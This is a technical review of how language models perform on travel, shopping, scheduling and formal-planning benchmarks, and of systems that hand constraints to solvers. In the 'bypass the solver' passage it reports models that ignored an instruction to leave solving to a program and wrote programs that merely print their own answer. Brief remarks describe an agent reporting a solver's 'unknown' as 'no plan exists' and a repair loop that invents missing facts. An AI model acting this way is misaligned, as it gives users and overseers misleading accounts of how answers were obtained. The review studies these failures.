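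A model can do well at shopping and poorly at travel. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has the best shopping result on the March leaderboard of *DeepPlanning*, at 61.6%, but completes only 5.9% of the travel plans. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on travel and gets 56.2% of the carts right. Xiao and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-27B from 46.7% to 60.8% with their search method, using about 122 model calls per task. A model with 27 billion parameters can therefore match the leading models of early 2026 on these tasks if it has enough compute to search.

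The shopping score is also stricter than a test of joint feasibility. When the answer key requires the cheapest cart, a more expensive one fails even if it has every requested feature and stays within the budget. *COMPASS* (2025), another travel-planning benchmark, scores feasibility and optimality separately and reports that agents often find an acceptable plan without finding the best one for the user. DeepPlanning's shopping failures include both unusable carts and usable ones that weren't the cheapest, so 61.4% is a lower bound on how often GPT-5.2-high returned a usable cart. The travel score doesn't have this problem because its program accepts any itinerary that passes the checks.

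### TREK and needs that nobody stated

Qi and colleagues built TREK around a synthetic database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Of its 800 requests, 533 are feasible, and the rest test whether agents recognise an impossible trip. The program scores nine dimensions:

- whether the plan includes everything the user asked for
- whether every booking exists in the database
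- whether the plan covers the destination, for single-city trips
- whether it covers all the destinations, for multi-city trips
- whether it stays within the budget
- whether visits fall within opening hours
- whether the traveller can get from one place to the next in time
- whether the bookings suit the traveller's unstated needs
- whether the agent correctly refuses an infeasible request

The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, produced a complete plan for 46.2% of the feasible requests. Kimi-K2.5 was second with 17.1%, the median was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro completed none. Regional restrictions prevented the researchers from including any Claude models, and GPT-5.6 was the only closed frontier model tested, so the median mostly reflects weaker models.

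Most of GPT-5.6's failures concern unstated needs. It failed to meet them on 53.7% of the requests that had them, while its next-worst dimension, travel time, had a failure rate of 13.3%. About 85% of all TREK requests have unstated needs. If that share also holds for the feasible requests, roughly 85% of GPT-5.6's failed plans missed at least one unstated need.

These needs appear in a request only as a type of traveller, such as "with children" or "photography". TREK has 13 types, each with a list of suitable facilities. A family's hotel passes if it has at least one item from a list that includes baby cots and stroller storage. Some of these needs are hard constraints that a good assistant should infer, such as a wheelchair user's need for an accessible room. Others are preferences at most, such as a photographer's hotel having scenic rooms or sunrise wake-up calls. TREK's program treats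 them all as necessary, so an agent can fail by not guessing what is on a list.

Even so, this dimension partly measures joint success. The program looks for a match for every combination of traveller type, kind of service and city. Two traveller types in two cities can require 12 matches across hotels, attractions and cars, and a single miss means failure. The published failure rates don't separate agents that misunderstood a need from agents that understood it but left out one booking.

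Without this dimension, GPT-5.6's complete-plan rate would be between 46.2% and about 86%, since only 86.3% of its plans passed both the opening-hours and travel-time checks. Weaker models have more basic problems. Kimi-K2.5 passed both of those checks in 44.8% of its plans, and in 78.2% of cases Nova-Pro left out something the request required.

The agents also had only 15 tool calls per request, including the one that submits the plan, though travel-time calculations and notes did not count towards the limit. One hotel search can cover several cities, but each flight search covers a single route. An agent that searched separately for the needs of three traveller types, across hotels, attractions and cars, would use nine calls before looking for a flight. It could avoid this by reading the facilities listed in ordinary search results. GPT-5.6 scored 90.4% for efficiency, which suggests it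 rarely used many more calls than the minimum.

The cap nevertheless weakens one of TREK's main claims, that its reference plans prove a perfect score is achievable. They prove that a perfect plan exists for every request, but they don't include the searches needed to find it. TREK's 46.2% therefore applies to GPT-5.6 with a particular set of tools and a tight limit, and it isn't directly comparable with DeepPlanning's 61.5%, which was measured with a limit of 400 calls.

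Qi and colleagues also report that reasoning didn't help, citing plan completion rates of 6.6% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 17.1% for Kimi-K2.5. They acknowledge that these are different versions of the model, so the comparison is much weaker than DeepPlanning's tests of the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Longer lists and late changes

*WorldTravel* (2026), another travel benchmark, claims that models' planning breaks down at around ten constraints. But a steady decline can look like such a breakdown. If a model meets each constraint 92% of the time and its errors are independent, the share of plans that meet every constraint falls below half at nine constraints, even though the ninth is no harder than the others.

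TREK's requests contain 8 to 12 constraints, with an average of 9.9, and GPT-5.6 completed nearly half of the feasible requests. Benchmarks count constraints differently, so this does not refute WorldTravel's result, but it makes a fixed limit at ten constraints unlikely. The kind of constraint probably matters as much as the number. In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, accuracy falls as the Qwen team adds price limits and then coupons, both of which link one purchase to another.

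Users also change their requirements after an agent has made a plan. Suppose an agent has found a trip within budget and the traveller then mentions that they are bringing a dog. The only hotel that takes dogs may put the trip over budget, and it may be too far from the museum for the afternoon visit. An agent that checks only the new constraint will miss both problems.

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) tests language models by revealing constraints over several turns. Models that did well when given every constraint at once did not reliably do well when constraints arrived later. They also sometimes dropped an important earlier constraint to satisfy a less important new one. The tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the results may not hold for current models.

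*Trip+* (2026) extends the idea to 153 conversations with 570 user turns. The traveller's situation changes in some conversations and the environment changes in others, so the agent must replan. At each turn the agent can return a plan, ask for clarification, or report that no solution exists. The agents tested often lost track of what the traveller originally wanted.

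## Evidence from scheduling, resource allocation and formal planning

When a travel or shopping plan fails, it isn't always clear whether the agent missed a fact, misread a need or made choices that don't work together. Researchers who study scheduling and formal planning usually put every fact in the prompt and choose the constraints themselves, so they can add constraints of a particular kind and see when plans start to fail.

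### Adding constraints to a project schedule

R-ConstraintBench, which Jain and Wetter released in August 2025, starts with projects that have only precedence rules. It has 200 levels of difficulty, with k rules at level k. A mixed set adds limited resources, downtime, time windows (earliest start times and deadlines) and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. A final set presents the same kinds of constraint as a plan for moving server racks between two data centres. The models had no tools and only one attempt at each problem.

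A model's breakpoint is the first level at which it correctly schedules fewer than seven of the ten problems. In the table, "over 200" means the model correctly scheduled at least seven at every level tested.

| Model | Precedence only (five layers) | Mixed constraints | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | over 200 | over 200 | 95 |
| o3 | over 200 | over 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | over 200 | 40 | 61 |
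| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 6 | 1 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that the main bottleneck is the interaction between constraints, not the depth of the precedence rules. This fits seven of the nine models they tested, but GPT-5 and o3 stayed above the mark at every level of the mixed set. Both fell below it on the data-centre problems, but Grok 4 did better on those than on the mixed set. The levels of the two sets also aren't equivalent, because a data-centre problem at level k has k rules linking different racks as well as four rules within each rack.

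The experiment also can't show which of the added constraints hurts performance, since the mixed set introduces them all at once. The deadlines may be responsible, because without them a planner can run the tasks one at a time, in any order that follows the precedence rules, and wait out each period of downtime. That schedule may be very long, but it never overloads a resource or overlaps two tasks, so only a deadline can rule it out.

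One of the sample data-centre problems shows how a deadline can do this. Two racks share a forklift and a convoy, and neither rack is ready for transport until after the convoy becomes unavailable at minute 41. The convoy returns at minute 88 and is unavailable again from minute 169 to 203. Transport takes 33 minutes for rack 1 and 58 for rack 2, so the convoy can make only one trip in the 81 minutes before it becomes unavailable again. If rack 1 goes first, rack 2 leaves at minute 203 and arrives at 261, and its 41-minute installation ends at minute 302, two minutes after the deadline. Sending rack 1 first breaks no rule at the time, but it causes the plan to miss the deadline more than three hours later.

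Every problem in the benchmark has a solution, so Jain and Wetter's "infeasibility analysis" covers invalid schedules, not impossible requests. In o3's failures, 93.7% of the errors broke precedence rules. For Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly half of the errors were overlaps between tasks that had to be kept apart. Resource and downtime errors made up at most 11.2% of any model's errors. These shares don't measure how hard each kind of rule is to follow, because a problem with 150 precedence rules offers many more chances to break one of them than to overlook a period of downtime.

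### Why some operations problems are much harder than others

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 problems from ten areas of operations research, such as choosing warehouse sites and routing vehicles. The commercial solver Gurobi found an answer to every problem and proved that no better one exists. A separate program checked the models' answers against every constraint.

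In these results from February 2026, GPT-5.2-pro did best, with feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems, but only 30.5% of its answers were both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.0% and 21.5% on the same measures, but it returned no usable answer to 13 problems. Most such failures in the study occurred when models used up their token budget while reasoning.

The averages hide very large differences between areas:

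| Area | Feasible, average of six models | Feasible, GPT-5.2-pro | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 100% | Total cost over budget |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 70% | Minimum order sizes, conditional rules about vendors |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 85% | Too little rest between shifts |
| Portfolio choice | 66.7% | 65% | Minimum shares for groups of assets |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 65% | Missed delivery windows |
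| Bin packing | 26.7% | 70% | Bins that do not exist |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 5% | Tasks given too little time |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% | Too few hours on a task, unbalanced workloads |

Part of the explanation is probably how easily a model can meet the constraints by choosing a cautious plan. In facility location, opening one more site adds capacity and shortens distances, which makes most of the constraints easier to meet. The budget is the main limit on opening more sites, and most of the violations were budget overruns. Models also seem to have chosen cautious plans, since the median feasible answer cost 9.4% more than the cheapest feasible plan and none came within 0.1% of it.

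Crew assignment has no comparable direction in which a plan can be safely adjusted. Giving a worker extra hours to cover a task may unbalance the workloads, and a colleague with time to spare may not be qualified to do it. Tso and colleagues describe these as problems where each constraint is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying all of them together is not. Only one of 120 attempts succeeded, and the failures broke 38 different kinds of rule.

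Other differences may have little to do with how the constraints interact. In project planning, all six models gave tasks too little time on nearly every problem, which Tso and colleagues interpret as a misunderstanding of how durations work. Yet the same models averaged 76.7% on job-shop scheduling, where operations also have durations. One difference is that a job-shop answer lists only start times, while a project plan lists both start and finish periods. A two-period task that starts in period 3 finishes in period 4 if the finish is the last period of work, but in period 5 if the finish is the start plus the duration. If a model used the first convention and the checker used the second, correctly timed tasks would look one period too short.

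Bin packing has a similar problem, because models referred to bins by names such as "b2-1" that weren't in the prompt. Project planning and bin packing together account for 49% of the 4,314 violations in the study. The low score on crew assignment is therefore better evidence that models struggle with coupled constraints than the low scores on these two. Each area has only 20 problems, which each model attempted once, so small differences between areas mean little.

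Models also made mistakes when they calculated totals for their own plans. GPT-5.2-pro reported the wrong total cost, profit or other objective for 22 of the 200 problems, with a median error of 13.7%. An agent that relies on such a total could approve a plan that is over budget.

### From five blocks to several hundred

In formal planning, the model gets an exact description of the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, became a standard test of formal planning in language models. Many of its tasks come from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. These tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but early language models could not solve them reliably.

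Natural Plan, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests more familiar kinds of planning: trips, meetings and calendars. Its meeting tasks include travel time between locations, and *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) still uses them. *RunAgent* (2026) reproduces one of the calendar tasks, which asks for an hour when three people can meet on a Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. One of them is free only from 14:30 to 15:30, and the other two are free then as well. Solving this task takes little more than finding that hour and checking it against the other two calendars.

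Current models need to be tested on harder planning tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models with planners that had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and used a program to validate every plan. In their updated results, which include a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

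Gemini relied little on familiar names. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, it still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5's total fell to 152. The classical planners still use far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on a single processor core.

Results again varied by domain, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, and 44 of 45 in Childsnack, where it makes sandwiches for children with allergies. In Sokoban, where the agent can push boxes but not pull them, it solved only 15, while the best planner solved 22. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so one wrong move can make the goal unreachable.

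Corrêa and colleagues found that models did particularly well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed the well-known routine of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This always works in the standard version of the puzzle, and any valid plan passes this test, however long it is.

### Constraints that rule out the usual plan

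An extra constraint can make such a routine unusable, for example by forbidding the robot to put a particular block on the table. In October 2025, Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence constraints halved performance. They later also tested Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the share of problems each model solved by writing the plan itself.

| Model | Up to 15 blocks | With one constraint | 50 blocks | With one constraint |
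|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 59% | 97% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92% | 48% | 68% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 54% | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 28% | 4% | 3% |

Adding blocks alone barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's score, but the extra sentence lowered it by 39 points on the small problems and 55 on the large ones. A model can therefore seem unaffected by problem size until a constraint rules out its usual method.

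The added sentences are of several kinds. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to swap the red and the blue. This normally takes four actions. A sentence requiring the model to move the yellow block immediately after the red one raises the number to six. Other sentences change the starting state or the goal, which can make the problem easier. For example, if all three blocks start on the table, two actions are enough.

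Some of the loss may come from problems that have no solution. Huang and colleagues allow such problems, for example swapping the two blocks when no stack may ever be more than one block high. Their score counts only valid plans, so no model can get credit for these problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 76 of the 100 small problems when it wrote formal specifications for a planner to solve, so at least 76 have a solution. When it planned by itself, it must have missed at least 17 solvable problems.

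Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, avoid impossible problems and add up to ten constraints. These apply to the whole course of a plan, not only to its final state. If a plan passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, a constraint can require that a condition φ:

- holds in every state (Always)
- holds in at least one state (Sometime)
- holds during at most one unbroken stretch (AtMostOnce)
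- holds only after another condition ψ has held (SometimeBefore)
- is followed by ψ, either at once or later (SometimeAfter)

To check a plan against these rules, a model has to keep track of what has already happened as well as the current state. In one example, an agent must reach a red ball in a grid of rooms, which takes four actions without constraints. Three constraints are then added: a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must be in another room during that visit or later. The shortest plan now takes 14 actions, because the agent has to carry the box by a different route.

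The generator picks constraints that the shortest unconstrained plan would break and rejects any that follow from earlier ones. Each added constraint therefore removes an easy solution, whereas most everyday requests include some constraints that make no difference.

In Blocksworld, o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. If each constraint independently had a 76% chance of being met, the rates for three, five, seven and ten constraints would be 44%, 25%, 15% and 6%. With only 30 problems for each number of constraints, the measured decline is compatible with these rates, so it is not evidence of a sudden collapse at a particular number.

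Adding constraints also lengthens the shortest plan, though, which gives a model more steps to get wrong. One of o3's invalid plans failed when the agent tried to pick up a box it wasn't facing, an error that broke none of the added constraints. The o3 figures also count valid plans as failures if they are too long. But even without the length requirement, most of the reasoning models failed on most problems with ten constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, so newer models may do better.

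### Number, tightness and type of coupling

The number of constraints predicts failure fairly well within one kind of problem, but poorly between kinds. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports August 2026 results for 13 models on 1,132 classic scheduling problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a feasible schedule for 57% of ordinary projects with about 30 activities, 23% of those with about 60, and 4% of those with about 90 or 120. Yet it did almost perfectly on job-shop problems, which have more than twice as many constraints on average.

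The next table covers 470 of the problems. The researchers wrote each one twice, once in plain wording and once with new names, different phrasing and the constraints in another order. The average constraint counts are for the full benchmark.

| Kind of problem | Average number of constraints | GPT-5.5 feasible, plain wording | GPT-5.5 feasible, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with a choice of methods for each activity | 740 | 89.0% | 53.0% |
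| Job shops | 696 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary projects | 322 | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| University timetables | 157 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Nurse rosters, 28 days | 107 | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| Nurse rosters, 7 days | 30 | 100.0% | 91.2% |

In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each machine handles one operation at a time. Every rule therefore concerns only two operations, and a schedule is feasible if no pair breaks a rule. In a project, several activities can share a resource, so checking every pair is not enough.

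But the coupling alone can't explain the drop from 82% to 20% on ordinary projects, because GPT-5.5 had to solve the same 100 problems both times, with only the wording varied. It seems to have lost track of the requirements when they were harder to read. Projects may be especially sensitive to this because one misread precedence rule or resource need can invalidate the whole schedule. Changing only the order of the constraints made no difference to GPT-5.5's typical rate of violations, but it affected five weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, by more than random variation would explain.

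The pattern across kinds of problem is also specific to GPT-5.5. The 13 models averaged only 14.5% on the full set of job-shop problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. Sharma and Sharma ran the models at their default settings and told them to output only the schedule. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the job-shop problems in ConstraintBench, which gave it a large reasoning budget. Those were different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the model can clearly do better than its score of zero at default settings.

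No study in this group varied tightness on its own, but ConstraintBench's results allow an estimate of its effect. Suppose each facility-location problem also had a cost limit 5% above the cheapest possible plan. Only 28 of the models' 120 answers would meet it, so the feasibility rate would fall from 85.0% to 23.3%. An equally strict profit target in the production problems, where a company chooses how much of each product to make, would lower the rate only from 83.3% to 80.0%, because the models' answers there were already close to the best possible, unlike their facility-location answers. The true drop in facility location could be smaller, since models that knew about the cost limit might have looked harder for cheap plans.

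## Handing the constraints to a solver

None of the language models that Tso and colleagues tested could answer every problem in ConstraintBench. The solver Gurobi did, but it accepts only formulas, and people make requests in ordinary sentences. Many planning systems therefore use a language model to translate the request into formulas and a solver to search for a plan that satisfies them.

### From a request to an answer

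A typical system works in five steps:

1. The model reads the request and lists its constraints, such as three nights, no flights and a budget of $1,900.
2. It fetches the data that the constraints depend on, such as train times and room prices.
3. It writes a formal specification, which defines the variables, the values they may take and the conditions they must meet.
4. The solver returns a plan or a proof that none exists, or it runs out of time.
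5. The model explains the result to the user.

Sometimes the model writes only part of the specification. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes a travel system in which the model only converts the request into JSON for a solver to use.

The choice of solver depends on the problem. A satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that make a set of logical formulas true, and a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers. An integer-programming solver, such as Gurobi or CPLEX, minimizes or maximizes a quantity subject to a set of inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A constraint-programming solver starts with a finite set of possible values for each variable and alternates between trying values and deleting those that can no longer work. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from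 a starting state to a goal, usually from a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

The three meetings in one room take a few lines of Python with Z3, a widely used SMT solver:

```python
from z3 import *

end = 11
A, B, C = Ints("A B C")
s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(And([And(t >= 9, t + 1 <= end) for t in (A, B, C)]), "window")
s.assert_and_track(A != B, "A and B")
s.assert_and_track(B != C, "B and C")
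s.assert_and_track(A != C, "A and C")
print(s.check())
```

The start times are whole hours, so two one-hour meetings overlap only if they start at the same time. With `end = 11`, the program prints `unsat`, which means no schedule exists. Calling `s.unsat_core()` then returns the labels of a set of conflicting constraints, in this case all four. With `end = 12`, the program prints `sat`, and `s.model()` gives a schedule such as A = 9, B = 10, C = 11.

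### A solver for TravelPlanner

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to TravelPlanner, where GPT-4 had completed only 4.4% of the test requests by itself. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a request, the steps that turn it into constraints, and Python code for those steps. For a new request, the model writes similar steps in English, such as "first transportation happens at first day". It then translates each step into code that calls the search tools and Z3.

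The system completed 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2% with GPT-4 and 67.8% with Mistral Large. GPT-4's rate rose to 97.0% when it first summarised each request in JSON.

The system rarely returned a bad plan. With Claude 3 Opus, 939 of the 954 plans it returned met every constraint. The other 46 requests got no plan, although each had a solution. Some of these timed out because Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes.

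Part of this success is due to the human-written examples. Their code covers almost every kind of constraint in TravelPlanner, so the model mainly had to adapt it. The exact wording of the prompts mattered less. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, GPT-4 still completed 86.7% of the 180 validation requests, down from 93.3%.

The method also worked on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o one travel example and a short description of each of four new tasks, such as dividing jobs among robots. It found an optimal plan in 89% of 100 scenarios, while an agent that planned with tools but no solver did so in 1%.

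### From a conflict to a suggestion

A solver can also help when a request is impossible. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips between ten world cities, and 27 of these requests were impossible for more than one reason. The researchers also altered 12 TravelPlanner requests to make them impossible.

For such a request, Z3 returns the conflicting constraints, with labels such as "invalid flight for transportation 0". In one example, the model then checked for flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and found none, so it looked up other destinations and suggested one. If the traveller agrees to a suggestion, the model edits the code and runs the solver again. Otherwise it suggests something else.

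In tests of this process, one simulated traveller accepted every suggestion, and the others each refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. Within 20 rounds, the system reached a feasible plan in 81.6% of the Christmas cases and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner cases. Its lowest rate was 61.5%, on the Christmas trips when travellers refused to change the budget.

With a limit of ten rounds, the average success rate for the Christmas trips was 78.6%. Hiding the solver's reasons from the model lowered it to 63.7%, and removing the solver lowered it to 25.2%. The version without a solver had only one round, so that comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution. But the full system reached 63.7% after three rounds, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the solver. These scores count any feasible plan that the traveller accepts as a success, so they don't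 show whether the system gave up more of the original request than it had to.

A conflict set that a solver returns may include constraints that don't contribute to the conflict. To make the set minimal, a program can remove one constraint at a time and solve again. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the program discards the one it removed. Otherwise, it puts that constraint back. In the earlier example, this procedure discards the projector constraint and keeps the other four.

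A program can find out how far a requirement must move by adding a slack variable, which measures how much a constraint is exceeded, and having the solver minimise it. In the meeting example, `t + 1 <= end` becomes `t + 1 <= end + u`, and the smallest workable `u` is one hour. With a fourth meeting it is two hours, so one calculation resolves several overlapping conflicts. CPLEX and Gurobi offer both conflict sets and repairs with slack variables, according to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025). The developer must still decide how heavily to penalise each change, for example whether an extra $100 is worse than leaving a day later.

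Operations researchers have long built tools to explain minimal conflict sets, also called irreducible infeasible subsets (IISs). *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) mentions ANALYZE, an expert system from the 1980s, and introduces OptiChat, a GPT-4 chatbot that explains an IIS in plain language and answers questions about it.

In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to answer questions about a plan. Suppose a student asks why a degree plan leaves out a course. The system adds the course as a constraint and asks the solver for a plan at least as good as the original. Here `unsat` means only that adding the course would make the plan worse, which the student might accept. If the solver returns `unsat`, the system extracts the IIS, arranges its constraints in a graph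 with a plain-language reason for each, and gives the graph to a language model to write the explanation. These explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those written without the graph. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn that without such help, language models sometimes call a feasible alternative infeasible.

An agent that has an IIS can still make a bad repair. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) inserted errors into working supply-chain models, such as a production capacity far below demand. Agents could request the IIS and had 20 steps to make each supply-chain model feasible again. On average, 22 commercial and open AI models succeeded in 27.6% of cases, while small models trained for the task succeeded in 97.2%. But about a quarter of the feasible repairs made no business sense. An agent can restore feasibility by relaxing a capacity limit until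 a warehouse orders ten times what it can physically handle, just as a travel agent could raise the budget until some trip fits.

### Repairing and improving specifications

A solver's error messages can also help a model correct its specification. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Fast Downward, a classical planner. The model describes the starting state and the goal in PDDL. If the planner cannot read the description or finds no plan, the model gets a report of the problem and makes a small correction, up to five times. In one example, the description includes a package, a truck and two places but omits the connection between them. The planner finds no plan until the model adds that connection.

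This repair loop helped much less than fine-tuning. The planner could solve 9.7% of the descriptions it could parse from Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, 80.1% after fine-tuning, and 80.7% with the loop added. The loop added 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

Every task in this test had a solution, so the loop could safely treat "no plan" as a mistake. But if a request is infeasible, for example because no road connects the two places, the loop encourages the model to invent a road. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that writes optimisation models from business descriptions, has the same weakness because it asks the language model to revise any specification that is infeasible. Its developers propose a classifier to separate modelling errors, which justify another attempt, from contradictions in the request, which the system should explain to the user.

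Agents can also make a correct specification faster to solve. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (August 2026), Voboril and Szeider gave an agent based on GPT 5.6 Sol the specifications of 15 optimisation problems. The agent wrote several alternatives, tested them on three small examples and chose one. With 60 seconds of solving time, the new specifications produced better solutions than the originals in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons and worse ones in 281.

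To catch mistakes, the agent's test program inserts each new solution into the original specification and uses the solver to check that it is valid. In one run, the agent deleted an inequality it considered redundant. Its argument was correct for optimal solutions but not for the unfinished ones a solver returns when time runs out, and the test program rejected the change. All the solutions in the final 1,500 comparisons were valid. Testing and selection seem to have mattered more than the agent's ability to revise its work, since choosing the best of five independent attempts gave about the same improvement.

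### Where the guarantee stops

Like a certificate, a solver's guarantee covers only the formal specification. Let F again be the set of plans that meet the request, and let G be the set of plans that meet the specification. A plan from the solver is certain to lie in G. It is certain to be usable only if

G ⊆ F

which means that the specification permits nothing that the request forbids. If the solver reports `unsat`, then G is empty. This proves that the request is impossible only if

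F ⊆ G

which means that the specification forbids nothing that the request permits.

If the model omits the constraint that A and C must use the room at different times, the solver can schedule both at 9:00, producing a plan that satisfies the encoded constraints but not the original ones. If the model instead adds an unrequested one-hour break between meetings, even the 12:00 version becomes `unsat`, and the agent falsely reports that no schedule exists.

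*LLMAP* (2025), a study of route planning, gives an example of a missing constraint. An SMT solver had to plan a route with several errands, but its specification didn't require the errands. The solver tended to send the traveller straight to the destination, which broke none of the other constraints.

Incomplete data has the same effect as an added constraint. If an agent fetches only the first page of hotels, `unsat` means only that none of those hotels fits the budget, and a cheaper one may be on the second page.

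When a solver times out without an answer, it has not shown whether a valid plan exists. *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026) describes an interface for CP-SAT, Google's constraint-programming solver, that has separate results for "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable", "optimum" and "unknown". An agent that reports "unknown" as "no plan exists" is claiming something the solver has not proved.

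### How often the translation is wrong

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on 4,577 instances of 100 kinds of problem. For each kind, a model wrote one program, and that program had 256 seconds to solve each instance. The researchers compared programs in plain Python with programs that passed the constraints to CP-SAT, either through Python or through MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints. In the table, "wrong" means the program returned an answer that the verifier rejected.

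| Method | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% |
| Plain Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 10.2% | 29.2% |
| CP-SAT through Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| CP-SAT through Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6% | 10.0% | 18.4% |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | GPT-5.3-Codex | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 4.4% | 41.2% |

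When these models used CP-SAT through Python, 11% to 12% of the answers they returned were therefore wrong. Most of the missing answers were timeouts. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the 12 problems that produced the most, and all of them came from mistranslation. In 38%, the model dropped one or two constraints from a long description. Another 36% came from ambiguity about the output format, which may be partly the benchmark's fault. In 16%, the model imposed the rules of a familiar problem, and in 10% it misread special values in the data, such as a zero that marks a missing entry.

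A model's familiarity with a language seems to matter more than how well the language suits the task. The MiniZinc and Python programs in this experiment used the same solver, but the models wrote far more working programs in Python. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they compared four formal languages on block-stacking and navigation tasks with an added constraint. PDDL usually did much better than SMT code. PDDL3, which adds special syntax for constraints to PDDL, did worse than ordinary PDDL because the models made more syntax errors in it.

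Error messages helped fix syntax, and after up to three revisions most remaining errors were about meaning. Typically, the specification lacked a property the constraint depended on. Larger problems and unfamiliar names also exposed this weakness. Without added constraints, writing specifications worked better than direct planning on problems with 50 blocks, and nonsense names barely affected its performance. With one constraint, performance on problems with nonsense names fell by at least two thirds for every model tested.

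A model can also bypass the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models told to leave the solving to a program. In 85% of them, the model worked on the solution in its reasoning anyway. Most programs then solved the problem again, but 9% reused some or all of the model's answer, and a few just printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search. A program that prints a correct answer looks just as reliable in tests as one that computes it.

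### Checks on the translation

Asking the model to review its own specification catches some errors but misses many important ones. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates visible errors, where the code crashes or the solver reports infeasibility, from silent ones, where the solver returns an answer to the wrong problem. Silent errors were more common on a set of industrial problems. Three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7% of the visible errors and 21.4% of the silent ones.

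Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to recognise faithful specifications. They trained it on pairs of programs that both ran, only one of which gave the correct optimal value. If a specification scores too low, the system searches for another, and it can revise the overall modelling strategy as well as individual formulas. Accuracy on the industrial problems rose from 47.6% to 64.3%. The specifications came from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, so the gain may be smaller for current frontier models.

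This check cannot confirm that a request is infeasible, because Zhou and colleagues count every infeasible result as an error and exclude such results from the training data. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) handles infeasible requests better. Its repair system treats "infeasible" as a legitimate result, and a separate language model compares the variables, constraints and data with the original description. That model can return "unsure" as well as "pass" or "fail".

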